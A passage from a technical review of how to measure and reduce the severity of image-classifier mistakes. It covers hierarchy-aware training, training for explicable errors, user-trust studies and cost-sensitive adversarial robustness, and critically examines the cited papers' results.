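|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FGVC-Aircraft** | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 79.57% | 2.09 | 0.43 | 2.10 | 0.56 |
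| Cross-entropy with rule | 79.30% | 2.08 | 0.43 | 1.74 | – |
| HAFrame | 80.55% | 2.00 | 0.39 | 1.74 | 0.86 |
| Hier-COS | 81.75% | 2.09 | 0.38 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 77.77% | 2.33 | 0.52 | 2.25 | 0.54 |
| Cross-entropy with rule | 77.63% | 2.30 | 0.51 | 1.11 | – |
| HAFrame | 77.53% | 2.24 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Hier-COS | 77.79% | 2.21 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
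| **iNaturalist-19** | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 70.86% | 2.23 | 0.65 | 1.95 | 0.46 |
| Cross-entropy with rule | 70.67% | 2.16 | 0.63 | 1.17 | – |
| HAFrame | 71.13% | 2.05 | 0.59 | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| Hier-COS | 71.15% | 2.06 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| **tieredImageNet-H** | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 73.63% | 6.95 | 1.83 | 5.66 | 0.58 |
| Cross-entropy with rule | 73.54% | 6.89 | 1.82 | 4.82 | – |
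| HAFrame | 73.70% | 6.90 | 1.82 | 4.96 | 0.87 |
| Hier-COS | 72.22% | 6.70 | 1.86 | 4.81 | 0.94 |

Hier-COS does about as well as HAFrame on the top prediction. Its clearest gain is in accuracy on FGVC-Aircraft, though its mistakes there were no milder than those of cross-entropy. The paper's text reports a 0.68-point gain in accuracy over HAFrame on iNaturalist-19, but the table shows a gain of 0.02.

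On tieredImageNet-H, Hier-COS made about 15 more mistakes per 1,000 pictures than HAFrame, and the total height of its mistakes was about 46 greater. Making the same mistakes as HAFrame plus 15 fairly mild ones would give the same result, so Hier-COS's lower average severity isn't evidence of better answers. Sani and Anand suspect that their loss doesn't allow for classes at different depths. The result also casts doubt on the claimed benefit of giving more dimensions to classes that are harder to separate. Of the four trees, tieredImageNet-H is the only one where the number of dimensions varies between bottom-level classes, and accuracy fell on it.

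Hier-COS has its largest lead on HOPS, the ranking score that Sani and Anand introduced in the same paper. They don't report HOPS for cross-entropy with the minimum-expected-cost rule, which also sorts the lower ranks by distance in the tree. The rule's AHD@5 is within 0.04 of Hier-COS's on all four data sets, so its HOPS might be close too. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement in ranking requires a new network.

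Hier-COS can also work with a trained network whose existing layers stay frozen. Sani and Anand tested this with vision transformers, training only the added layers for ten passes through the data. On iNaturalist-19, accuracy was 80.81%, compared with 78.39% for a baseline that trained only an output layer with cross-entropy. AHD@1 fell from 0.37 to 0.33, but mistake severity stayed about the same (1.73 against 1.72), so the gain came entirely from making fewer mistakes. On tieredImageNet-H, accuracy fell from 75.10% to 74.71%, but AHD@1 improved slightly, from 1.69 to 1.67. Hier-COS had an advantage over the baseline because it had several extra layers to train. Training the same layers with cross-entropy would show how much the tree contributes.

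### Is a new network worth the trouble?

The methods differ in how much of the network they change. This table gives their effect on iNaturalist-19 with the same type of network, ResNet-50:

| Method | What changes | What needs training | AHD@1, from cross-entropy to method | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-expected-cost rule | The choice of answer | Nothing | 0.65 to 0.63 | Authors of HAFrame |
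| HAF | One classifier per level, three extra losses | The whole network | 0.65 to 0.63 | Authors of HAFrame |
| HAFrame | Fixed class vectors, extra layers, one extra loss | The whole network | 0.65 to 0.59 | Its own authors, then those of Hier-COS |
| Hier-COS | One axis per category, extra layers, new losses | The whole network, or only the extra layers | 0.65 to 0.59 | Its own authors |

HAFrame has the best evidence because researchers who developed a competing method repeated its tests and found similar gains on three of the four data sets. On tieredImageNet-H, HAFrame's gain in accuracy over cross-entropy shrank from 0.37 points to 0.07. Adding a second network that recognises only genera may be better for anyone able to run two networks. With ResNet-18, this brought AHD@1 on iNaturalist-19 down to 0.76, compared with 0.83 for HAF.

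All three methods train on the same tree that the metrics use, so the user needs to trust that tree. If the user later changes it, the network needs more training. The angles in HAFrame and the tree distances in Hier-COS are symmetric, so neither method can treat missing a person as worse than a false alarm.

Hier-COS may be easier to adapt to the consequences of mistakes because, according to Sani and Anand, it could use any grouping of classes, even one that isn't a tree. A driverless car's network could then have an axis for "things to brake for", shared by people and kangaroos. Sani and Anand have tested only ordinary class trees.

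## Training for mistakes that people find reasonable

A class tree shows how far apart two labels are, but not whether a person would find it reasonable to confuse them. Olmo and colleagues tried to train classifiers whose mistakes match what people expect. They took the idea from research on robots.

### From robot plans to wrong labels

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its cheapest plan, but it would baffle anyone watching. A plan is explicable if it is close to what the observer expects. The robot should therefore choose the plan that minimises:

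Cost of the plan + α × distance from the expected plan

A higher α gives more weight to the observer's expectations. Suppose breaking the bulbs has a cost of 1 and a distance of 1 from the expected plan, while switching off the lights has a cost of 3 and a distance of 0. With α = 5, the totals are 6 and 3, so the robot uses the switch. With α = 1, the totals are 2 and 3, so it breaks the bulbs.

The robot doesn't know what the observer expects, so Zhang and colleagues estimate those expectations from examples. People watch a plan one action at a time and label each action with the task it seems to serve. One simple measure of explicability is the share of actions they can label. In one example, a rover that should be collecting resources drives to a neighbouring square and straight back, and the observer can't see what the return trip is for. If that were the only puzzling action out of ten,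 the plan would score 0.9.

*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) instead calculates the expected plan from a model of what the observer believes about the robot. It then compares the robot's plan with the expected one in three ways, and trains a program to predict people's ratings from the results. One of the three measures is the share of actions that appear in only one of the plans. If a car turns left, parks and then switches on its left indicator, but the observer expected only the turn and the parking, this share is 1/3.

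Explicable behaviour isn't always predictable. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), behaviour is explicable if it fits any plan the observer might expect, and predictable if it also narrows down what the robot could do next. If a classifier called every kangaroo a bottle, it would soon be predictable, but people still wouldn't find the mistake reasonable.

The idea changes somewhat when applied to classifiers. An explicable robot still darkens the room, though with more effort, but a classifier that makes an explicable mistake has still given a wrong answer. Such a mistake is an improvement only if a milder mistake is useful in itself. If training for explicable mistakes has a drawback, it is likely to be lower accuracy.

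### The weighted loss

Olmo and colleagues represent people's expectations with a matrix W, in which Wᵢⱼ is higher the more reasonable it is to mistake class i for class j. They made three versions, from people's labels for individual pictures, from their survey of class pairs, and from WordNet path similarity. For a picture of class i, the loss is:

Loss = −Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ln pⱼ

Suppose the true class has a weight of 0.55, a similar class 0.40 and a very different class 0.05. The network gives the true class a probability of 0.2, so its answer is wrong either way:

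| Probability of similar class | Probability of different class | Cross-entropy | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.61 | 1.82 |

The paper's first lemma covers this kind of swap. The two weighted losses differ by (0.40 − 0.05) × ln(0.7/0.1) = 0.68. Both factors are positive whenever the similar class has the higher weight and gets the larger probability, so the more reasonable mistake has the lower loss.

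A second lemma covers smaller shifts of probability, but holds only above a certain threshold. The formula shows why. If the true class stays at 0.2, the loss is lowest when the other two classes share the remaining 0.8 in proportion to their weights. With weights of 0.40 and 0.05, they get about 0.71 and 0.09, so the loss penalises extra probability on the class weighted 0.05 only once it exceeds 0.09. With weights of 0.10 and 0.05, the best split is about 0.53 and 0.27, so the loss would not penalise extra probability on the less reasonable of two unreasonable answers until it exceeded 0.27.

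Olmo and colleagues also plot the loss for two wrong classes with weights of 0.40 and 0.50, and find that this loss does little to discourage either mistake. If the weights add up to one, the true class has only 0.10, and the network would learn to predict a wrong class. The true class must therefore have the highest weight in its row.

The weighted loss that Olmo and colleagues use is the same as training on soft labels, so it distorts the network's probabilities in the same way. If the weights are path similarities and average 0.1 across the wrong classes, the true class gets about 9% of the total target weight with 100 classes and about 1% with 1,000.

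### Why a low loss is a poor measure

In the first version of their paper, from 2020, Olmo and colleagues used the weighted loss on test pictures as their measure of explicability. They trained four ResNet networks on CIFAR-10, one with cross-entropy and one with each version of the matrix. Olmo and colleagues give these results on a poster, where a lower loss is supposed to mean more explicable mistakes:

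| Weights used in training | Accuracy | Loss by picture labels | Loss by class survey | Loss by WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 91.85% | 14.76 | 5.04 | 16.05 |
| Picture labels | 83.61% | 2.26 | 1.89 | 2.31 |
| Class survey | 91.17% | 3.05 | 1.31 | 3.27 |
| WordNet | 86.03% | 2.35 | 1.57 | 2.46 |

The cross-entropy network scores by far the worst on all three measures of explicability. But it classifies most of the test pictures correctly, and the weighted loss penalises confident answers even when they are right. In the example with weights of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, giving the true class 0.98 and the others 0.01 each produces a loss of 2.08, which is higher than the 1.82 for putting 0.7 on the very different class. A network could therefore improve its score by assigning lower probabilities to its correct answers, without changing any of its mistakes.

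Olmo and colleagues say on their poster that egregious mistakes should make the loss infinite and explicable ones should not, but the formula doesn't do this. The loss becomes infinite whenever a class with a positive weight gets a probability of zero, even if the network is certain of the right answer.

Another result suggests that the loss mostly measures confidence. Olmo and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10+, which has a distribution shift, and expected less explicable mistakes. Instead, the cross-entropy network's loss by picture labels fell from 14.76 to 8.25, more likely because the network was less confident about unfamiliar pictures than because its mistakes became more reasonable.

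Olmo and colleagues came to distrust this measure too. They thought the loss values on CIFAR-10+ favoured the network trained on the class survey, but people rated that network's mistakes the least reasonable among the three weighted networks. In the 2021 revision, they therefore used new scores and asked people to rate the mistakes.

### Results with the new scores

Both new scores compare networks on pictures that they all get wrong. The hard score counts the pictures on which a network's answer is closer to the true class than the competing network's. The soft score also counts ties. If two networks made exactly the same mistakes, each would have a hard score of zero and a soft score equal to its number of mistakes. The hard score is therefore more useful for telling networks apart.

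A network can improve its average severity by making extra mild mistakes on pictures that the other network gets right. The hard score avoids this problem by comparing only the mistakes that both networks make. But it ignores the extra mistakes, so it has to be read alongside accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy network had the best accuracy and explicability, contrary to the impression given by the loss values. On CIFAR-10+ and a subset of ImageNet, the weighted networks mostly had better explicability scores than the cross-entropy network but lower accuracy.

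For CIFAR-100, Olmo and colleagues took a trained VGG network, which is older and much larger than the ResNet, and trained it further with WordNet weights. They also made a shifted version of the test, CIFAR-100+. On CIFAR-100 itself, accuracy rose from 70.48% to 70.55%. That gain is only seven pictures out of 10,000, but they credit it to the weighted loss. The hard score was 127 for the original network and 157 for the weighted one.

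In their examples of improvement, the original network classified flowers as crabs and plates, and a girl as a dolphin, while the weighted network's predictions were closer in meaning to the correct labels. One picture labelled "television" shows a person on a screen. The original network predicted "snake" and the weighted one predicted "boy", which is wrong according to the label but describes something in the picture.

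On the full ImageNet, accuracy fell from 79.68% to 78.74%, or about nine extra mistakes per 1,000 pictures. Olmo and colleagues also examined 15 ImageNet pictures using Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced an answer. The weighted network tended to rely on smaller areas, often the object itself. For example, it classified an envelope as a binder, focusing on parts of the envelope, while the ordinary network classified it as a laptop and relied more on the background. Fifteen pictures are too few to establish a general difference.

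The most direct evidence comes from people, who rated how explicable the mistakes were:

| Test set | Ordinary network | Weighted networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.456 | 2.897 |
| CIFAR-10+ | 0.741 | About 1.7 to 1.8 |

If the ratings ran from 0 to 4, as in the earlier survey of class pairs, the average ImageNet mistake went from somewhat unreasonable to somewhat reasonable. On CIFAR-10+, even the weighted networks' mistakes were still rated below the midpoint.

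### How convincing are these results?

The automatic scores favour the weighted networks because Olmo and colleagues measured how close an answer was using an average of the matrices they had used for training. The cross-entropy network's win on CIFAR-10 is more notable as a result, since it was trained without any of those matrices. On the other sets, a better score might mean only that a network had learned its training targets.

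The difference on CIFAR-100 could be due to chance. If the hard scores count only strict wins, one network's answer was better than the other's on 157 + 127 = 284 shared mistakes. If the networks were equally good, we would expect each to win 142 times, with a standard deviation of about 8.4. The weighted network's 157 wins are about 1.8 standard deviations above that, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

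The paper also gives percentages that don't match these counts. It reports that both networks gave the same wrong answer on 69.19% of the shared mistakes, the weighted network's answer was closer on 18.3%, and the original's was closer on 12.6%. The ratio between the last two is 1.45, but 157/127 is only 1.24. The mismatch matters because the percentages would be much stronger evidence than the counts. With 2,000 shared mistakes, for example, the weighted network would be closer on 366 and the original on 252, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

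The treatment of ties may be one cause. The percentages add up to about 100%, which leaves no room for pictures on which the networks gave different answers that were equally close to the truth. Such ties should be fairly common with WordNet, because path similarity depends only on the number of links. This is a guess that only the original predictions could confirm or rule out.

The human ratings depend on which pictures people saw, though not on the matrices. The two tests used only 50 and 60 images, and Olmo and colleagues picked them for the severity of the mistakes instead of at random. This can make another network seem better when it isn't. On the pictures where one network made its most absurd mistakes, almost any other network will look better, because its answers can hardly be worse. Even without this problem, the ratings would describe only the most severe mistakes. A random sample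 of each network's mistakes would give a fairer comparison, as would ratings for a second ordinary network trained from a different random start.

The VGG comparison has a similar flaw, because the weighted network had extra training and the original did not. Giving the original the same amount of extra training with ordinary labels would show whether the weights caused the difference in results.

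Still, the weighted networks seem likely to make somewhat more reasonable mistakes, though the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The gap in the ratings is large, and on CIFAR-10+ all three weighted networks got similar ratings even though their matrices came from different sources. Soft labels also made the average mistake milder in tests by Bertinetto and colleagues. There is little sign that asking people about class pairs works better than using WordNet, at least for these everyday classes.

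The choice of weights would matter more for classes where a reasonable mistake can be harmful. Olmo and colleagues suggest combining three sets of weights, which cover a mistake's explicability, its consequences, and its effect on social prejudice. They add that surveys about social prejudice should ask people who know about it, or at least give participants some guidance. Someone would still have to decide how much an odd answer matters compared with a dangerous one, and for a driverless car the danger should presumably count for far more.

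### Comparing networks with people's own mistakes

Another approach is to compare a network's mistakes with those that people make on the same pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposes a measure called error consistency, which asks whether two observers are right and wrong on the same pictures more often than chance would predict. If c is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance, then:

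Error consistency = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose a person is right on 95% of pictures and a network on 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 85.5% and both wrong on 0.5%, so the agreement expected by chance, e, is 0.86. If they match on 90% of the pictures, error consistency is 0.04/0.14, or about 0.29. The correction for chance is needed because two accurate observers will match on most pictures whatever their mistakes are like, so a 90% match alone is weak evidence that their mistakes are similar.

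Error consistency does not measure which wrong label each observer chose. If a person mistakes a blurred dog for a cat and the network labels it an aeroplane, the measure counts this as a match because both are wrong. A network could therefore have high error consistency and still make absurd mistakes, as long as it made them on pictures that people also find hard.

A measure of explicability should also depend on which wrong label the network chooses. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, define the reasonableness of a chatbot's mistake as the share of reasonable people who would misunderstand a question in the same way. For pictures, this would be the share of people who choose the same wrong label as the network. If 30% of people think that a blurred horse is a deer, the answer "deer" would score 0.3 and "ship" probably zero. This share would be easy to calculate from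 the CIFAR-10 labels that Peterson and colleagues collected.

This would still miss some mistakes that people accept but wouldn't make themselves, such as calling a clearly visible car a truck. Asking people to rate a sample of actual mistakes avoids this problem but takes more work for each new network.

### Do reasonable mistakes preserve trust?

Olmo and colleagues want explicable mistakes partly because they believe absurd ones destroy users' trust. Their ratings measure how reasonable a mistake seems, not whether people would keep using the classifier.

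Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, interviewed 15 students and engineers with a background in machine learning who had looked at the answers of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with accuracies of 51%, 65% and 83%. Five said they liked it when wrong answers were at least plausible, such as one animal mistaken for another. But one engineer said the first error he noticed destroyed his trust. Heuer and Breiter leave open whether a classifier with plausible mistakes is preferable.

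The best evidence that plausible mistakes preserve trust comes from a study of a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real conversations in which the user asked the same question in different words and got different answers. Parents had rated the two answers equally useless, but one much more reasonable. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is more reasonable than advice on baby food. About 450 current or expecting parents saw the reasonable answers, and about 450 others saw the unreasonable ones.

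Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger among those who saw unreasonable answers. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to articles on parenting. In the group that saw reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% in the other group (p = 0.005). About 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and 6 (1.3%) in the second went on to use it.

The answers were equally useless, so this experiment separates how reasonable a mistake is from how much harm it does. An image classifier could have a similar effect on its users, but a label is much simpler than a written answer, and people may judge it differently. Dreyfuss and Raux also think the participants drew the wrong conclusion, since most of the chatbot's answers are highly useful and its odd mistakes are weak evidence about the rest. More reasonable mistakes would have encouraged people to use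 a good system, but they could just as easily encourage people to use a bad one.

Changing how the system is presented might also help. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to choose between an AI system and humans for easy and hard mathematics problems. The AI was better only at the hard ones. When it had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when it was a plain "black box". People seemed less inclined to assume that problems they found easy would also be easy for the AI when it had fewer human features. The experiment had only 117 participants, but changing the presentation requires no retraining and doesn't reduce accuracy.

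Other researchers have varied how hard a task is for people, instead of how far the answer is from the truth. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 sentences from descriptions of laptops and jackets, each with a label that supposedly came from a classifier. Ten sentences were easy to classify, ten were difficult, and ten were practically impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Three invented classifiers each got eight sentences wrong, so all had an accuracy of 73%, but each made its mistakes in a different group of sentences. Forty-five people judged each classifier:

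| Sentences with the mistakes | Accuracy that people perceived | Labels in that group that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 21% |
| Difficult | 73% | 58% |
| Impossible | 78% | 67% |

People thought that the classifier that made its mistakes on impossible sentences was more accurate than it was, apparently because they accepted many of its wrong labels (last column). Only two of the ten labels in each group were right, so someone who spotted every mistake would accept 20% of them. People came very close to this for the easy sentences but accepted 67% of the labels for the impossible ones, which means that they accepted at least 59% of the wrong labels. Several participants said that they had accepted the given label when in doubt.

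Some of the trust that understandable mistakes preserve may therefore come from people not noticing them. The same could happen with pictures. Most people would notice if a program called a beagle a fire engine, but many would accept "basset hound". As an invented example, suppose one network makes 80 mild mistakes and 20 absurd ones, while another makes 100 mild ones. If users catch 20% of the mild mistakes and 90% of the absurd ones, they miss 66 of the first network's mistakes and 80 of the second's. Mild mistakes may do less harm, but where a mild-looking mistake is dangerous, such as confusing two related mushrooms, an absurd answer would be safer because the user would be more likely to check it.

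Users may also fail to learn from experience how reliable a system is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people discussed questions with an AI adviser. Participants learned how much to rely on the adviser only when they were told the correct answers. Without this feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Someone who can't tell dog breeds apart and never finds out the correct breed is in a similar position when using a classifier.

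There is also evidence that the kind of mistake makes little difference to how much people use an AI tool. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new tasks, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

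| What people saw | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One failure | $0.27 |
| Three failures | $0.24 |
| Five failures | $0.21 |
| Failures on simple diagrams | $0.23 |
| Failures on complex diagrams | $0.25 |

More failures clearly lowered the bids, but the difference between failures on simple and complex diagrams was small enough to be chance (p = 0.16). Given the margin of error, failing on simple diagrams could still plausibly lower bids by about $0.03, as much as two extra failures did. In a questionnaire, people's general expectations of AI fell slightly more after failures on simple diagrams than after failures on complex ones.

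Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange failures if the pattern is easy to learn. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, so it was fairly obvious where the tool failed. This fits the distinction between explicable and predictable robots. A user who knows that a classifier always fails on kangaroos can work around the problem, even if the wrong label makes no sense.

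These results don't necessarily contradict those from the parenting chatbot, because a wrong answer to an easy question can still be close to the right one. Only the chatbot experiment varied how reasonable the answer was, which is closest to what explicable training tries to change. A direct test for image classifiers would show people two networks with the same accuracy, one that makes reasonable mistakes and one that makes absurd ones. It should measure how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, because more trust is useful only if people don't also accept more mistakes.

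## Severity under changed images and deliberate attack

Most of the severity tests so far used images similar to the training images. In use, classifiers are also given images affected by fog or dirty lenses and drawings in unfamiliar styles, and they are sometimes deliberately attacked. Standard benchmarks cover these conditions, but they score every error as equally bad.

### What robustness benchmarks measure

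ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures that a program has damaged, for example with noise, blur or artificial fog. Its five levels of "severity" refer to the strength of the damage, not the seriousness of the mistakes. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. All three base their scores on the share of wrong answers.

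Other benchmarks use adversarial examples, which are pictures changed very slightly to make a network misclassify them. AutoAttack is a standard set of programs that search for such changes, and RobustBench is a public ranking of networks that uses it. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly after every attack up to a fixed size. Every mistake lowers this score equally, whether the network mistakes a lamppost or a person for a tree.

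Rescoring ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R by severity requires no new pictures, only averaging the LCA heights or costs of the network's existing answers instead of counting errors. The earlier driving example used costs of 100 for a missed person, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a tree–lamppost swap. With those costs, a network that makes 180 swaps, raises 15 false alarms and misses 5 people on 1,000 foggy pictures has a total cost of 755. A second network that makes 120 swaps, raises 10 false alarms and misses 20 people on the same pictures has a total cost of 2,170. The second network is more accurate, at 85% against 80%, but its total cost is almost three times as high.

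ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which complicates measuring severity by tree distance. If a network may choose only among those 200, many close relatives of the right answer are missing, so its mistakes will look more severe than they would with all 1,000 classes. A fair comparison uses ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes.

### Severity as a predictor of accuracy

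Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, tested whether the severity of a network's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet pictures predicts its accuracy on changed ones. Their reasoning is that both depend on which features the network has learned to use. A network that recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks will probably make mistakes such as "flamingo". One that relies on the grass in the background may answer "lion", and will also fail on a drawing of an ostrich without any grass.

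They tested 75 networks. Of these, 36 had learned from ImageNet's class labels and 39 were vision-language models such as CLIP. The table shows R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line can account for:

| Test pictures | R² from accuracy on ImageNet | R² from severity on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 (new photographs, collected like the originals) | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.08 | 0.82 |
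| ImageNet-R | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions) | 0.27 | 0.92 |

Severity is a much better predictor on the four sets that differ strongly from ImageNet. This result doesn't depend entirely on WordNet. Shi and colleagues also built 75 trees automatically by grouping classes whose pictures produced similar features in a trained network. With these trees, severity's average correlation with accuracy was somewhat lower on the four sets, for example 0.71 instead of 0.88 on ImageNet-R.

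However, much of the correlation may come from the difference between the two families of networks. Shi and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy predicts well on most of the sets when only networks of the same family are compared. It fails when the families are mixed, because CLIP-like models do better on changed pictures than one would expect from their ImageNet accuracy. Any measure that separates the two families would then look like a good predictor. The 39 vision-language models are also fairly similar, since 37 of them are versions of CLIP or its open-source counterpart. And nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what CLIP was trained on, so drawings may not have been new to it.

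The severity measure also has a familiar weakness, which is that a model can lower its average by making extra mild mistakes. Shi and colleagues use a distance based on information content, and their figures are too high to be averages over all pictures, so they must be averages over mistakes alone. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 73.3% accuracy and an average distance of 6.54, while a CLIP model built on a similar network has 57.9% and 6.33. Averaged over all pictures, CLIP's distance is higher, at 2.66 against 1.75. CLIP would still get 6.33 if it made all of ResNet-50's mistakes plus 154 slightly milder ones per 1,000 pictures. CLIP was nevertheless far more accurate on ImageNet-R, with 56.2% against 36.1%, so the average over mistakes is useful for prediction even if it doesn't show that CLIP's mistakes do less harm.

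Shi and colleagues add that their measure is a poor guide for test sets that resemble ImageNet, and they expect it to distinguish less well between networks when there are few classes. In their main comparison, they measured only accuracy on changed pictures, not how severe the mistakes were. Severity could be calculated from the same predictions.

### Does training on softer labels help with changed pictures?

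If severity and robustness have a common cause, training for milder mistakes might improve both. Shi and colleagues tested this by training a new final layer on top of six existing networks, with a loss that combined cross-entropy and soft labels from WordNet. They then averaged the weights of this layer with those of a layer trained on cross-entropy alone. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet stayed almost the same, and accuracy on the changed sets rose:

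| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.4% to 69.4% | 19.7% to 20.7% | 31.9% to 33.8% | 1.1% to 1.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% to 79.8% | 25.5% to 27.7% | 36.5% to 42.5% | 10.3% to 16.2% |
| ViT-L | 76.8% to 76.8% | 28.4% to 29.2% | 42.2% to 43.6% | 10.6% to 11.5% |
| Swin | 83.1% to 83.2% | 30.3% to 31.4% | 43.5% to 45.3% | 29.5% to 32.7% |

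ResNet-50 gained about 6 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The other five networks gained an average of only about 1.6 points on each. Averaging two final layers is the same as averaging their scores, which can help by itself. The baseline had only one layer, so two averaged cross-entropy layers would have been a better comparison.

Peterson and colleagues had tried something similar in 2019 with people's labels for individual pictures. Because those labels cover only CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, they trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 of these at a time and tested them on the 50,000 pictures normally used for training. For a stronger shift, they made a set called ImageNet-Far from shrunken ImageNet pictures of related animals and objects, counting a zebra as a horse, for example, and an ibex as a deer.

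The human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far, which removed about 6% and 4% of all mistakes, respectively. Peterson and colleagues stress that the accuracy gain grows with the shift, but there are also more mistakes to remove on ImageNet-Far. The networks' second choices matched people's about 5% more often, which is closer to what a severity metric would measure. The networks were also much less confident when wrong but only slightly less confident when right, which should help any decision rule that relies on probabilities.

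It is less clear that labels for individual pictures are necessary. In a further test, Peterson and colleagues gave extra training to networks already trained on CIFAR-10. For one of them, a VGG network, cross-entropy on a slightly shifted set fell from 0.79 to 0.62 with ordinary labels, to 0.51 with human labels averaged by class, and to 0.49 with human labels for each picture. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra training and from information about classes. Class averages can also do harm. When Olmo and colleagues trained a network on such averages, accuracy on the shifted set CIFAR-10+ fell from 48.80% to 43.23%.

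### Why an attacker differs from chance

Unlike fog, an attacker can choose which mistakes a classifier makes. Suppose a car's classifier sees 1,000 pictures of people and mistakes nine for kangaroos and one for a tree. The average severity is low because the car brakes for kangaroos. Yet an attacker may be able to change 300 of the 1,000 pictures so that the classifier answers "tree". The low average reflects how rarely the "tree" mistake happens by itself, but doesn't measure how easily someone can cause it.

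Let Rᵢ be the set of answers that an attacker can get for picture i, including the answer for the unchanged picture, and yᵢ its true class. The average cost under the worst attack is:

Worst-case cost = (1/N) Σᵢ max C(yᵢ, j), with j running over the answers in Rᵢ

Unlike the expected cost, this counts only the costliest answer within reach, however rare it normally is.

The size of the allowed change also needs a definition. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can count the same as a small change to all of them. Neither norm matches human vision well. For example, a slight rotation is a large change under both, though people hardly notice it.

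Peterson and colleagues report that training on human labels also makes networks significantly more resistant to attack. Such claims call for caution, because researchers have repeatedly found new attacks that break defences that had withstood earlier ones. A certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a certain size can alter the answer, is stronger evidence.

### Guaranteeing only what matters

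Ordinary robustness certificates cover every wrong answer. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, argue that this uses much of a network's capacity on mistakes no attacker would care about. A malware writer wants a classifier to call the malware harmless, and gains nothing if it calls harmless software malicious. Zhang and Evans therefore use a cost matrix to mark which mistakes matter.

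In the simplest version, every entry in the cost matrix is 0 or 1. The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of pictures for which one can't rule out a change to a costly class. Suppose an attacker can turn 40 of 100 pictures into some wrong class, but only 5 into a costly one. Robust accuracy is 60%, and the cost-sensitive robust error is 5% if all 100 pictures belong to classes for which some mistake is costly. If only 50 do, the error is 10%, because Zhang and Evans leave the other pictures out.

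When mistakes have different costs, the robust cost adds up the costs of all the wrong answers that can't be ruled out for each picture, then averages these sums over the pictures. This can exaggerate the danger. If an attacker could make a car's classifier label a person as either a tree or a lamppost, at a cost of 100 each, the robust cost for that picture would be 200, even though the classifier can give only one answer at a time.

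Their certificates build on a method by Wong and Kolter. Many networks repeatedly apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Given the largest allowed change to the pixels, a program calculates the range of values that can enter each ReLU. It then replaces the function's bent line with a triangle that contains it. For example, if the input can lie between −1 and 3, ReLU turns an input of 1 into an output of 1, but the triangle allows any output from 1 to 1.5. This makes the calculation much easier, but it includes some outputs that the network could never produce.

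The program then finds a lower bound J on the true class's score minus a costly class's score. If J is above zero, no allowed change can make the network choose that costly class. If J is below zero, the picture may still be safe, because the triangles might have made J lower than the smallest difference an allowed change can produce.

For training, Zhang and Evans add a penalty to cross-entropy. For a picture of class i, it is:

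Penalty = α ln(1 + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ exp(−Jⱼ)), with j running over the costly classes

The penalty is averaged within each class, and α controls its strength. With a single costly class, a cost of 1 and α = 1, the penalty is 0.05 when J is 3 and 1.31 when J is −1. Wrong answers without a cost don't contribute to the penalty, so training can focus on the others.

### What the certified training achieved

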